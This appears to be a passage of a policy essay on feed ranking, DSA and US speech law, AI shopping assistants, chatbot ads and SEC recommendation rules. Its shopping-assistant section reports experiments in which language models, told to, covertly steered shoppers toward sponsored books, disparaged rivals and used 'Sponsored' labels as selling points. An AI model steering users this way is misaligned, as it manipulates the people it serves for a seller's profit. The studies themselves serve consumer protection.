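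Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo, a 1% chance of replying to it and a 0.01% chance of reporting it. If we leave out other reactions, the photo scores 0.05 + 0.135 − 0.037, or about 0.15. She has a 4% chance of liking a stranger's post insulting a politician, a 3% chance of replying to it and a 0.05% chance of reporting it, so it scores 0.24. The insult ranks higher, although she is less likely to like it and five times as likely to report it. If a like counted 5 instead of 0.5, the photo would rank higher, with 0.60 to the insult's 0.42.

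Once a company decides to reward replies in its ranking, the feed can promote insults even if nobody there favours them. The models also learn from each reaction, so a user who answers one insult may soon see more of them. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) tested this kind of loop in a controlled experiment and found that personalisation combined with rewards for engagement made audiences more polarised.

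### Turning the ranking off

The largest early experiments seemed to show that ranking has no effect on political opinions. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta during the 2020 US election. For three months they gave a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, while a control group kept the ranked feed. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform.

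The change had large effects on what people saw and did. The researchers' press release, in Scimex's *Facebook and Instagram 'echo chambers' may not be driving our political polarisation*, gives the figures. People with the ranked feed spent 73% more time each day than the average US user, while people with the chronological feed spent 37% more. The chronological feed therefore cut people's time by about a fifth. On Facebook, it also raised the amount of content from untrustworthy sources by 69% and reduced uncivil posts by 43%.

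Guess and colleagues found that changing people's feeds had no significant effect on affective polarisation (hostility towards supporters of the opposing party), political knowledge or opinions about issues. Two parallel experiments, one removing reshared posts and the other showing fewer posts from like-minded sources, also found no measurable change in political attitudes. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, took the studies as a sign that there was little evidence that social media causes harmful polarisation. That conclusion went too far, because the experiments tested the effect of a different feed over three months, not the effect of having social media at all.

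The comparison also had a flaw. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to its ranking during the experiment to limit false claims of voter fraud. They estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% in that period. The control group's ranked feed therefore had less news from untrustworthy sources than usual, which makes the chronological feed look worse than it might have a year earlier.

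Stars and Stripes (2023) reported another objection from Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who disclosed thousands of the company's internal documents. She argued that by autumn 2020, thousands of users had already joined huge groups whose posts would flood a chronological feed. If she was right, turning off the ranking came too late to undo its effects.

### Turning it on

A later experiment on X supports Haugen's reasoning. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, studied 4,965 active US users in the summer of 2023, without the company's cooperation. They randomly assigned participants to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the experiment could measure the effects of turning the ranking on as well as off.

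Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked feed became more conservative in their views on policy and current events. The shift was 0.12 standard deviations, which is small compared with how much people's views differ. For example, 25% of those who switched thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. People who went from the ranked feed to the chronological one did not change their views. Neither switch changed affective polarisation or party allegiance.

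Gauthier and colleagues also found that the ranked feed was about 20% more likely than the chronological one to show conservative posts, 27% more likely to show posts from political activists, and 58% less likely to show posts from news organisations. People who turned the ranking on began to follow conservative activists. As a result, even their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never turned it on, which helps explain why turning the ranking off does so little.

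People who choose a chronological feed may differ from people who don't. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other characteristics, and the difference between turning the ranking on and off remained. They could not rule out differences in personality, such as a stronger wish for control.

### Changing what the ranking rewards

Two other experiments kept the ranked feed but changed its order. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024; revised version published in *Science*, 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to rearrange X feeds as people opened them. A language model identified posts expressing hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. The experiment had 1,256 participants and lasted ten days. Feeds were unchanged for the first three days, after which one treatment group saw far fewer of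 these posts and another saw more.

Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who saw fewer hostile posts became 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more became 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift with roughly three years of the rise in hostility between American parties. They measured the effect only a day after the experiment ended, so this comparison makes it sound more durable than the evidence allows. Most participants (74%) said they noticed no effect of the extension on their experience of X.

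In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested whether such effects last. They randomly assigned 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, X and Reddit to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives for six months around the 2024 US election. One alternative replaced political posts with others likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats. On average, the alternative feeds reduced affective polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties by about 1.5 degrees. Their users spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit but slightly more on X, and reported somewhat worse experiences.

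### Why the results differ

The experiments differed in what they changed and what they measured. A chronological feed removes both hostile and friendly posts, and on Facebook it also let in more untrustworthy content, so its effects may cancel out. Piccardi and colleagues changed only posts they had reason to think were polarising. Gauthier and colleagues found changes in opinions about current events, which are easier to shift in a few weeks than party loyalty.

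The platforms also differ. Politics made up about half of the posts that Gauthier and colleagues collected from X, but 13.5% of the Facebook feeds in the 2020 study. Even on the same platform, results can depend on the date. In simulations for *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), a chronological feed increased engagement in about a third of the months.

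Some of the disagreement may only be statistical. The 2020 experiments could reliably detect effects on affective polarisation of about 0.03 standard deviations or more. Stray and colleagues found an effect of about that size, so Meta's null result is compatible with a small real effect. All of these experiments changed the feeds of scattered individuals, while their friends' feeds stayed the same. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) notes that people with chronological feeds still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were ranked. Changing everyone's feed could have a larger effect, as Stray and colleagues expect, because people would adapt their posts to the new ranking.

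Ranking can change political views without generating any text. The measured effects are modest, though, and a chatbot's argument may change someone's views more in a single conversation. A feed makes up for this by reaching many people, who return to it every day for years.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act defines a recommender system as a fully or partly automated system that an online platform uses to suggest information to users or to determine its order or prominence, including in search results. An online platform is a service that stores its users' content and makes it available to the public. The runner's list of shoes therefore falls under the Act if the shop is a marketplace for other sellers, but not if it sells only its own stock.

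Article 27 requires platforms, except small ones, to explain the main parameters of their ranking in plain language in their terms and conditions. The explanation must include the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. If a platform offers several ways of ranking, users must be able to switch between them from the feed itself.

A platform can comply without publishing its weights. It can truthfully say that it considers likes and replies without revealing that a reply counts 27 times as much as a like, as it did on Twitter in 2023. Peters gives the example of a feed that shows a user a cycling video with the explanation that he has watched cycling videos before. The explanation is true, but it leaves out why the feed chose this video over thousands of others.

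Article 38 applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to infer or predict someone's traits, interests or behaviour. The alternative version could, for example, show posts in chronological order or list the most popular ones.

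The experiments suggest that this option will do little to change political opinions. Three-quarters of participants in the X experiment were using the ranked feed when they joined, because it was the default, and those who left it kept their views. The option is still worth having for someone who objects to a company guessing her moods and weaknesses, whether or not her opinions change. In El-Sayed and colleagues' terms, it addresses process harm better than outcome harm.

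Articles 34 and 35 require the same large services to assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks that their design creates, including risks to elections, public debate, health and children. The services must then take reasonable and proportionate steps to reduce those risks, which can include changing their recommender systems. Unlike the AI Act's ban, these articles do not require a regulator to prove a manipulative technique or significant harm to any individual. A ranking that shifted the politics of millions of people by 0.12 standard deviations could be a systemic risk even if nobody could identify an injured user.

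Deciding what the company should do about it is difficult. A regulator who ordered X to show fewer conservative posts would itself be steering political opinion. It is easier to justify requiring a platform to test its ranking and let outsiders check the results. Bagchi and colleagues note that platforms do not register important changes to their algorithms, and that there is no public record of most of Meta's emergency changes in 2020. They think laws such as the Digital Services Act, if regulators enforce them properly, could enable independent audits.

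Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act forbids platforms to design, organise or operate their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially distorts their ability to make free and informed decisions. It does not apply to practices already covered by EU consumer or data protection law, so its scope is fairly narrow. The European Commission proposed a wider ban on deceptive design in 2026. Article 25 most clearly covers menus, buttons and prompts, and it is less certain whether the order of posts could itself breach it.

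Most of these rules let a platform rank content as it likes, provided it explains how it does so and offers an alternative. Bassan argues in *Algorithmic Personalization Features and Democratic Values* that such regulation overlooks a harm to public debate. When a platform matches each message to receptive users, the people who would object to it or correct it never see it. Listing the ranking parameters or offering a second feed does not restore a common audience, and only the duties on systemic risk come close to addressing the problem.

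### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. In January 2025 it ordered X to hand over internal documents about its recommender system and keep records of future changes to it. In June it accepted binding commitments from the online marketplace AliExpress, including some on the transparency of its recommendations.

The Amsterdam District Court went further in October 2025, in a case that the digital rights group Bits of Freedom brought against Meta. Facebook and Instagram offered a feed without profiling, but the apps went back to the ranked feed when users closed them or moved to another section. The court ordered Meta to make the alternative easy to find and to keep it on once a user had chosen it. The ruling shows how the articles work together, since an option that keeps switching off gives users little choice. Meta said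 it would appeal.

The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, its first fine under the Act. It found that X's blue checkmark, which anyone could buy, misled users about whether X had verified an account. It also found failings in X's advertising archive and its treatment of researchers. The fine did not concern ranking, but in January 2026 the Commission extended a separate part of its investigation to the risks of X's recommender systems, including a planned switch to one based on Grok, the language model made by Elon Musk's company xAI.

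In February 2026, the Commission addressed ranking more directly in a preliminary finding against TikTok. It considered the app's design addictive, citing endless scrolling, automatic playback, notifications and the highly personalised recommender system, and suggested that TikTok would have to change the basic design of its service. The finding was not final, but in it the Commission treated a recommender system as a cause of harm that transparency alone would not fix.

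### Whether a ranking is the platform's own speech

An American version of Article 35 would face objections under the First Amendment, which protects an editor's choice of what to publish. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that forced newspapers to print replies from election candidates they had criticised. In 2021, Florida and Texas passed laws restricting how large social media platforms moderate and present posts. One federal appeals court compared the platforms to newspapers and blocked most of Florida's law. Another upheld the Texas law, reasoning that platforms exercise virtually no editorial judgement over posts that only algorithms review.

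The Supreme Court set both rulings aside in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) because neither court had considered everything the laws might cover. The majority still said that a platform engages in protected expression when it applies its own content standards to compile a feed such as Facebook's. It did not decide whether the same is true of feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave. Real feeds tend to predict users' reactions and also remove or demote posts under the platform's rules, so it is hard to know how many feeds fall into the undecided category.

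Two months later, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia used *Moody* against a platform. Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson died after copying a "Blackout Challenge" video, which dared viewers to choke themselves. TikTok's algorithm had placed the video in her feed. TikTok relied on Section 230, a 1996 law that protects online services from liability for information provided by others. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the court said that if a curated feed is the platform's own expression, Section 230 does not protect it. The court suggested that the answer might have been different if Nylah had searched for the video. It did not decide whether TikTok was to blame for her death.

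Other courts have disagreed. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), a different federal appeals court considered a claim that Facebook's algorithm had helped radicalise the man who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston. The court held that arranging other people's posts is part of a publisher's work, so Section 230 applies. A New York appeals court reached the same result in July 2025 in lawsuits over a racist mass shooting in Buffalo. It added that if ranking were the platforms' own speech, the First Amendment would protect them instead.

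Treating a ranking as speech does not rule out every claim against a platform, although that reasoning implies the platform wins either way. Newspapers have full First Amendment rights and can still be liable for defamation. A claimant must still overcome constitutional limits, which are demanding when the complaint is that lawful posts inspired a crime.

In September 2025, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the federal appeals court for the western states let most of a California law stand while litigation continued. The law stops platforms from giving children personalised "addictive feeds" without a parent's consent. The court reasoned that whether an algorithm expresses anything depends on how it works, and that one that only follows a user's behaviour may convey no message. Under this reasoning, platforms would have to show what their rankings express, which is harder for a company that describes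 its feed as a neutral reflection of users' tastes.

### Ranking by machine

Before the Supreme Court decided *Moody*, Peters argued that ranking by AI deserves less First Amendment protection than editing by a person. On this view, the amendment protects editors because free debate helps people reason for themselves, and a system that influences them covertly defeats this purpose. The company has also delegated to the system the judgement that the law is supposed to protect, since no employee considers most of the posts it ranks.

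Peters cites a 2021 experiment as evidence of what such systems can do. Australia's national science agency built an AI to exploit weaknesses in human decision-making, and it steered people to the intended choice about 70% of the time. But because the researchers designed it for that purpose, the experiment is little evidence of what social media feeds do.

Peters also argues that a recommender system always intends to influence its users, because it earns a reward when they engage. But Carroll and colleagues argue that a system has an incentive to change its users only if it optimizes for later clicks as well as the next one.

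The opposing view is that it makes no legal difference whether a human or an AI makes the decisions, a question a district court in Texas called "a distraction". People at the company still decide which reactions to predict and how much weight to give each, much as a newspaper editor might decide to print the ten letters that drew the most replies. This argument is good when the ranking carries out a choice somebody made, such as demoting insults, but weaker when the ranking has a tendency nobody chose.

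X's preference for conservative posts could be deliberate or accidental. Gauthier and colleagues note that an earlier study found the algorithm favouring right-wing content years before Musk bought the company. If an owner deliberately builds a political slant into the ranking, it resembles a newspaper's editorial line and has a strong claim to protection as speech. The claim is weaker if the slant is a by-product of ranking posts to get more replies. The law would then protect deliberate political influence more strongly than accidental influence, the opposite of what someone worried about manipulation would expect.

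### Recommendations as commercial speech

In *Recommender Systems as Commercial Speech*, West, Novelli and colleagues try to avoid this dispute. They accept that moderation, in which a platform applies its stated values, is fully protected. They see curation, which predicts what will hold each user's attention, as a means of selling advertisements and collecting data. They would treat curation as commercial speech, which the Constitution protects less than political speech.

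Courts judge restrictions on commercial speech by a test from *Central Hudson* (1980). If the speech is lawful and not misleading, the government must have a substantial interest in restricting it, and the restriction must directly advance that interest and be narrowly drawn. West and colleagues think that a law protecting children from harmful recommendations could pass this test. They advise legislators to write short laws on specific kinds of recommendation, because courts have blocked broad ones.

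The proposal fits the runner's list of shoes, since a shop that ranks products is proposing a sale, but it fits a feed of political posts badly. Newspapers also sell advertisements and choose stories to attract readers, without losing their full protection. West and colleagues answer with a 1989 case about Tupperware parties on a university campus, in which the Supreme Court treated a mixture of sales talk and home economics as commercial because nothing forced the seller to combine them. A platform could likewise recommend posts without selling advertisements. But a newspaper could also print articles without advertisements, so the same reasoning would wrongly make its articles commercial speech.

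The test is also harder to pass than they imply. They list a Massachusetts rule against tobacco advertising within 1,000 feet of schools as having passed, but the Supreme Court struck that rule down in 2001. For cigars and smokeless tobacco, it did so because the rule was too broad. A state that required chronological feeds to reduce polarisation would have to show that they do reduce it, and neither Guess and colleagues nor Gauthier and colleagues found that they did. A duty to disclose how a ranking works would be more likely to pass, because courts let states require factual information in commercial speech more readily than they let them restrict the speech itself.

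## Shopping assistants that advise and sell

A shop that ranks products can now add a chatbot that discusses them with customers. The same software can then pick a product and argue for it, and the shop's profit can influence both steps. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) tested how far a chatbot could steer a shopper's choice. Amazon and Walmart were already developing such assistants at the time.

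### From ranking to argument

Suppose a shop sells three pairs of shoes that might suit the runner, and gives each pair a score:

score = fit + *w* × margin

Fit is the shop's estimate, out of 100, of how well the pair suits her. Margin is the shop's profit on the sale, in dollars. The weight *w* is how many points of fit the shop will give up for one more dollar of profit.

| Shoe | Fit | Margin | Score at *w* = 0 | Score at *w* = 0.4 | Score at *w* = 0.6 | Score at *w* = 1.2 |
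|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 90 | $10 | 90 | 94 | 96 | 102 |
| Cushioned | 80 | $30 | 80 | 92 | 98 | 116 |
| Racing | 60 | $50 | 60 | 80 | 90 | 120 |

The wide shoe ranks first until the weight reaches 0.5, where the cushioned shoe's extra $20 of margin makes up for its 10-point disadvantage in fit. Above a weight of 1, the racing shoe ranks first, although it is a poor choice for a beginner with wide feet.

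The runner sees the order, prices and descriptions of the shoes, but not the fit scores, the margins or the ranking weight. When the shop raises that weight from 0.4 to 0.6, two pairs of shoes swap places and nothing else on her screen changes. She can still find the wide shoe in second place and read about its toe box.

Now the shop tells a language model to recommend whichever pair scores highest. At a weight of 0.6, the assistant tells her that the cushioned shoe is gentle on beginners' knees and would suit the three evenings a week she plans to run. It also mentions the wide shoe but says some runners find it heavy. All of this is true, and she can question any of it. But she can't see the shop's instruction or the advice she would have received at a weight of zero, which would have discussed her feet first.

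The assistant can also change what she wants, while the ranking only responds to what she already wants. If talking about knees raises her score for the cushioned shoe by six points and lowers her score for the wide one by six, she will sincerely prefer the cushioned shoe, by 86 to 84. Werner and colleagues give the example of someone planning a weekend trip nearby. The chatbot dwells on the unpredictable weather, mentions better places a short flight away, and passes the customer to a travel agent it has a deal with. An online shop's "frequently bought together" box can suggest an extra purchase, but if the customer declines, it can't respond with a new reason to buy.

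### Experiments with sponsored books

For *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, researchers at Princeton University asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers in the United States to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. The software randomly designated one in five of the displayed books as "sponsored", so these books were on average no better or worse than the rest. Someone who ignored sponsorship would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

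The researchers randomly assigned about 400 people to each of five versions of the shop. In one, people used a search engine that put sponsored books at the top of each page. In the other four, they talked to one of five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. One chat version put the sponsored book first but described it neutrally. In the other three, the researchers told the model to persuade people to take the sponsored book. One of these added a warning and "Sponsored" labels, and another instructed the model to hide what it was doing.

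| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books on top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat with persuasion, warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat with hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

For the detection score, the researchers asked people whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The score is the share of the books a person named that were sponsored, and it is zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

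The jump from 26.8% to 61.2% is the most informative comparison because both groups used the same chat window and only the instruction to persuade differed. Results were similar across all five models. The models almost always praised the sponsored books, often linked them to the reader's tastes, and wrote about 67 more words on them than on the others. They seldom invented facts. The tactics most strongly associated with success were adding caveats to the competing books and describing them flatly, as in the remark that some runners find the wide shoe heavy. This is only a correlation, since the models chose their own tactics.

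With the warning and labels, the share of people choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. That group's low detection score is odd, since the labels were on the screen. The researchers suspect that people saw the labels but didn't connect them to the chatbot's advice. Some may also have thought that openly labelled promotion didn't count as bias, in which case the score understates what they knew.

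It is less clear that the persuasion harmed anyone. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no reliable difference between versions. The researchers took this as a sign of genuine conviction, but most people in every version preferred the dollar, so the test reveals little about how much they valued their books. The chat versions also drew each sponsored book from the five closest matches to the participant's request, so the models seldom had to promote a poor match, whereas a shop that gave margin a high weight would promote the racing shoe.

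When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion versions but barely changed in the search version.

Werner and colleagues ran their smaller experiment in January 2024 with 528 people in the United Kingdom. Each person spent ten minutes asking a GPT-4 shopping assistant about two Haruki Murakami novels, then said which one they would buy. The researchers told the assistant to favour *Norwegian Wood* with some people and *Kafka on the Shore* with others, without lying. It told a participant who liked thrillers about the suspense in *Kafka on the Shore*. When another leaned towards *Norwegian Wood*, it agreed that the book was moving, then returned to the merits of *Kafka on the Shore*.

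About 36% of participants would have chosen the other book if the assistant had steered them toward it. This figure compares steering in opposite directions, so the effect compared with a neutral assistant would be smaller, about half as large if steering worked equally well both ways.

About 39% of participants did not notice the steering, but it also worked on those who did. Werner and colleagues had told everyone beforehand that the assistant served a seller who preferred to sell some books over others, so knowing about the seller's interest evidently did not cancel the effect of the steering. More people detected the steering than in the Princeton experiment, which may be partly because they received this notice, chose between only two books, and were offered a £2 bonus for answering correctly.

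Both experiments involved a single conversation about a cheap product. People buying a sofa or a laptop might check the advice more carefully. But a real advertiser would target the people most likely to want its product, which could make persuasion more effective than it was with randomly chosen books.

### Advertising in general-purpose chatbots

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By 21 October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, they were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them. ChatGPT had over 1.2 billion weekly users by then. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported that advertising was generating revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year at the end of August.

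OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a Q&A page for users, describes the company's advertising rules. People on the free plan and on Go, a paid plan, may see advertisements unless OpenAI identifies them as under 18. The advertisements carry labels and appear below ChatGPT's answers, and OpenAI is also testing them on the screen people see while waiting for an image. OpenAI keeps advertisements away from conversations about health or politics and accepts no political advertising.

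OpenAI states that payment does not affect ChatGPT's answers. Ads run on separate systems, and advertisers cannot shape or rank its answers. ChatGPT has no access to the ad below its answer unless the user shares it.

OpenAI does use the topic and intent of the current chat to choose an advertisement, even if the user has turned personalisation off. If personalisation is on, it can also use past chats, saved memories and earlier reactions to advertisements. Advertisers receive totals, such as the number of clicks, but never the conversations. OpenAI did not initially offer personalised advertisements in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. The website The Keyword reports that, under OpenAI's US privacy policy of April 2026, the company also receives purchase data from advertisers and shares cookie and device identifiers with marketing partners.

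EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how ChatGPT's advertisements are selected. The system turns the conversation into search queries and looks for matching advertisements, a language model picks candidates, and an auction determines placement and price. A different model writes a neutral introduction to each advertisement. OpenAI considers both relevance and the advertiser's bid, so its ranking resembles the shoe formula with the bid in place of the margin. OpenAI promises that the bid does not affect the answer above the advertisement.

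In this form, ChatGPT's advertising is closer to the book experiment's neutral placement than to its persuasion. A newer product, "Sponsored Agents", is closer to persuasion. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*, published in September 2026, introduced a test in which people who click on an advertisement can talk to a chatbot sponsored by the business. According to Choi (2026), writing for the Korean news site inews24, OpenAI labels these conversations as advertising and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's own answers and the user's earlier chat. The closest comparison in the book experiment is the version that combined persuasion with labels, in which 55.5% of participants chose a sponsored book. People who have clicked on a brand's advertisement may be more on guard than those participants were, because they know whose chatbot they are talking to.

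Google has put advertisements into AI Mode, the conversational part of its search engine. *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Google announced them for ten more countries, promised to label them clearly, and began showing them after follow-up questions in the United States. *Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads after Search growth slows* (Rijo, 2026) describes one answer to a shopper that contained four sponsored placements. *How To Advertise In Google AI Mode For Ecommerce* (Adam, 2026) explains that Google, rather than the advertiser, creates the advertisements from product data that merchants supply.

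Osmundson (2026) reported in *Google Privacy Update Lets Connected Apps Shape AI Mode Ads* that Google had updated its privacy policy so that information from a user's connected Gmail, Photos and Drive, as well as the conversation, can shape the advertisements in AI Mode. In December, Adegbola (2026) wrote in *Google prepares to bring ads to the Gemini app* that the company also planned to use conversations with its main chatbot to detect when someone may want to buy something.

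Company policies can change. In *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, Battelle (2026) noted the day after the launch that OpenAI had reserved the right to add "additional formats, objectives and buying models". He compared the modest first ads to early ads on Google and Facebook. Sponsored Agents arrived seven months later. Users also cannot check the most important promise, that payments do not influence answers, because an answer influenced by a small payment would look just like one that was not.

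### What a label would tell the runner

If the law required the shop to label sponsored suggestions and a manufacturer had paid for first place, the runner would know from the label why that shoe came first and could look at the next pair. But nobody has paid to promote the cushioned shoe. The shop earns more on it, and the shop's margins affect the scores of all three pairs, so it is not obvious which of them needs a label.

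The shop could use the formula to label any product that would rank lower if profit had a weight of zero, and name the product that would then come first. At a weight of 0.4 it would label nothing, because profit doesn't change the order. At 0.6 it would have to say that the wide shoe suits her better. Such a label would be more useful than "Sponsored", though the experiments did not test one.

Even a good label is less effective once the assistant starts trying to persuade the shopper. The label on the cushioned shoe doesn't cover the assistant's discouraging remark about the wide one, and the Princeton results suggest that such remarks matter a great deal. In the labelled version of the book experiment, some models even used the label as a selling point, presenting sponsorship as a sign of quality.

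Labels could still be useful for advertisements that sit apart from the advice. The Princeton researchers did not test them on neutral placement, which had so little effect that a label could hardly have reduced it. Werner and colleagues want guidance for chatbots like the letter that the US Federal Trade Commission wrote in 2002 about search engines, when it was unclear how advertising rules applied to paid search results. Such guidance would help with a labelled card below an answer, but it would be harder to apply to an answer in which every sentence might mix advice with promotion.

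### A duty of loyalty

A duty of loyalty would require an adviser to put the interests of the person it advises ahead of its own profit, as lawyers must for their clients. In the example, the shop would have to set the weight to zero and let the assistant argue for the wide shoe. The duty would still allow persuasion. If the runner wanted the racing shoe for its colour, a loyal assistant could try hard to talk her out of it.

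A shop that sets the weight to zero can still serve itself if it measures fit badly. Many shops rank products by how likely a customer is to click and buy, which is different from how well the product will suit her. A loyal shop would need to estimate whether she will still be happy with the shoes in six months, and count a lower price in a shoe's favour.

The duty also needs a limit. If a rival shop stocks a pair that would score 95, full loyalty would require the assistant to send her there. People don't expect a shop to do that, so a workable duty would probably cover only the products the shop sells and require the assistant to say that it considers no others. A general-purpose chatbot has no stock to sell, so people have more reason to expect it to name the better pair wherever it is sold.

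An inspector could check the shop's formula and its instructions to the model. As in the book experiment, she could also mark products as sponsored at random and count how often the assistant recommends them. If one in five is sponsored and the assistant recommends those products 40% of the time, sponsorship is influencing its advice. Werner and colleagues caution that language models are harder to audit than fixed rankings, because their answers vary and their training data contain biases. A model may favour a famous brand because more of the text it was trained on mentions that brand. The runner then gets worse advice even though no company has profited from disloyalty, so the duty should at least require companies to test for this bias.

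Companies would object that free assistants have to earn money somehow, but a duty of loyalty would still let them place advertisements beside the answers, as OpenAI does. OpenAI has already voluntarily adopted a large part of this duty by promising that payment won't influence ChatGPT's answers. If it secretly broke that promise, American law might treat this as deception, which broadly means misleading reasonable customers about something that matters to their choice. But only a legal duty would stop OpenAI from dropping the promise openly.

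Competition offers some protection, because people may abandon an assistant if they discover that it serves someone else's interests. But they have to notice the bias first, and in the book experiment only 22% of those who talked to an openly persuasive model reported any.

The Princeton researchers suggest measures short of a general duty. One is to separate recommendation from commercial goals, so that in the example the software choosing the shoes would never receive the margins. Another is to restrict the techniques a shopping assistant may use. The shop could then promote the cushioned shoe but would have to describe the wide one just as fully. This restriction would address the tactics most closely associated with steering and would be easier to check than loyalty, but the shop could still put the wrong shoe first.

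### The comparison with human salespeople

Shop assistants have long given advice while trying to sell. A shoe salesman may bring out a cushioned pair first and praise it warmly without mentioning that he earns a bonus for selling it. Few people want a law against this, and it may seem unfair to hold software that does the same to a stricter standard.

Supporters of stricter rules reply that a chatbot can have far more information about the customer. The salesman knows what the runner tells him and what he can see, while a chatbot she has used for months may have data showing that her knee hurts, that she has had a pay rise and that she hates being the slowest in her group. This is a sensible reason for limits on data, but neither experiment tested it, because both chatbots relied on what people told them during one short conversation.

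Scale is a second difference. A shop that raises its weight from 0.4 to 0.6 can change the advice to every customer the same evening. A chain with ten thousand salespeople would have to train them to make the same change, and some would ignore the training. But scale also makes software easier to supervise, because an inspector can read one formula and one set of instructions, whereas nobody records what salespeople tell their customers.

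The most persuasive reply is that people have reason to expect different things from a salesperson and a general-purpose chatbot. A customer in a shop knows that the staff are there to sell, but a chatbot that planned her training last week gives her no such cue when the subject turns to shoes, so she has good reason to expect the same disinterested help. This argument is weaker for a shop's own AI assistant, whose interest is plain from the start. The steering still worked on people who knew about the seller, but a good salesman's pitch can do the same, so accurate statements and an informative label may be all that the law should require there. The case for a duty of loyalty is stronger for a general-purpose assistant that invites people to rely on its judgement. The law already draws a similar distinction between human sellers, since some financial advisers owe their clients duties that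 a shoe salesman does not.

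## Investment apps and the legal meaning of a recommendation

In American securities law, a recommendation triggers strict duties, although people who worry about AI usually treat recommending as milder than persuading. Unlike a shoe shop, a stockbroker may not recommend whichever product earns it the most. A broker that wants to avoid these duties has to show that it recommended nothing. That has become easier to argue now that customers trade through phone apps, which can influence them without anyone telling them what to buy.

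### The test for a recommendation

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, set the current duties for brokers in a 2019 rule called Regulation Best Interest. The rule applies when a broker recommends a securities transaction or investment strategy to a retail customer, roughly someone investing for personal or family purposes. It does not define "recommendation" because, as the SEC explained in *Regulation Best Interest* (2019), a fixed definition could cover too much, too little or both.

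The SEC looks at the circumstances to decide whether a broker's message is a recommendation. It considers whether a customer could reasonably view the message as a "call to action" and whether the message would reasonably influence the customer to trade a particular security or group of securities. The more closely a broker tailors a message to one customer or a targeted group, the more likely it is to be a recommendation.

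General information does not count as a recommendation. A broker can explain diversification, compare the past returns of shares and bonds, or estimate how much money someone will need in retirement. A brochure on the risks and benefits of borrowing to buy shares is educational, but advising a customer to borrow for that purpose is a recommendation, even if the broker names no share. Educational material loses its exemption if it points to a particular security or strategy, either on its own or when combined with other messages.

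If a broker has agreed to check a customer's account every quarter and then does not suggest any changes, the SEC treats that silence as an implicit recommendation to hold. But the SEC's rule on recommendations does not cover trades that customers decide on themselves, even if the same broker also gives them recommendations.

### What the broker owes

A broker that makes a recommendation must act in the customer's best interest at that moment and must not put its own interest ahead of the customer's. It must disclose its conflicts of interest, but disclosure alone is never enough, because it must also take reasonable care over the advice and have policies for handling conflicts and complying with the rule.

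The duty of care requires the broker to know the product and the customer, including her goals, experience and tolerance for risk. The SEC's *Staff Bulletin* on this duty adds that the broker should consider reasonably available alternatives. Suppose two funds track the same index, but one charges 0.05% a year and the other charges 0.6%. On $10,000, the customer would pay $5 a year for the first fund or $60 for the second. The broker may recommend the more expensive fund, but only for a reason that relates to the customer, not because it earns a higher commission.

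The broker's duty is weaker than the full duty of loyalty that would make a shopping assistant ignore the shop's profit. The SEC accepts that brokers will always have some financial interest in what they recommend. The duty also ends with the recommendation, so the broker doesn't have to warn the customer if a recommended fund later becomes a bad choice, unless it has agreed to monitor the account. Investment advisers, including automated "robo-advisers", generally have a continuing relationship with their clients and owe them a fiduciary duty, a legal duty of care and loyalty.

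### Four messages from one app

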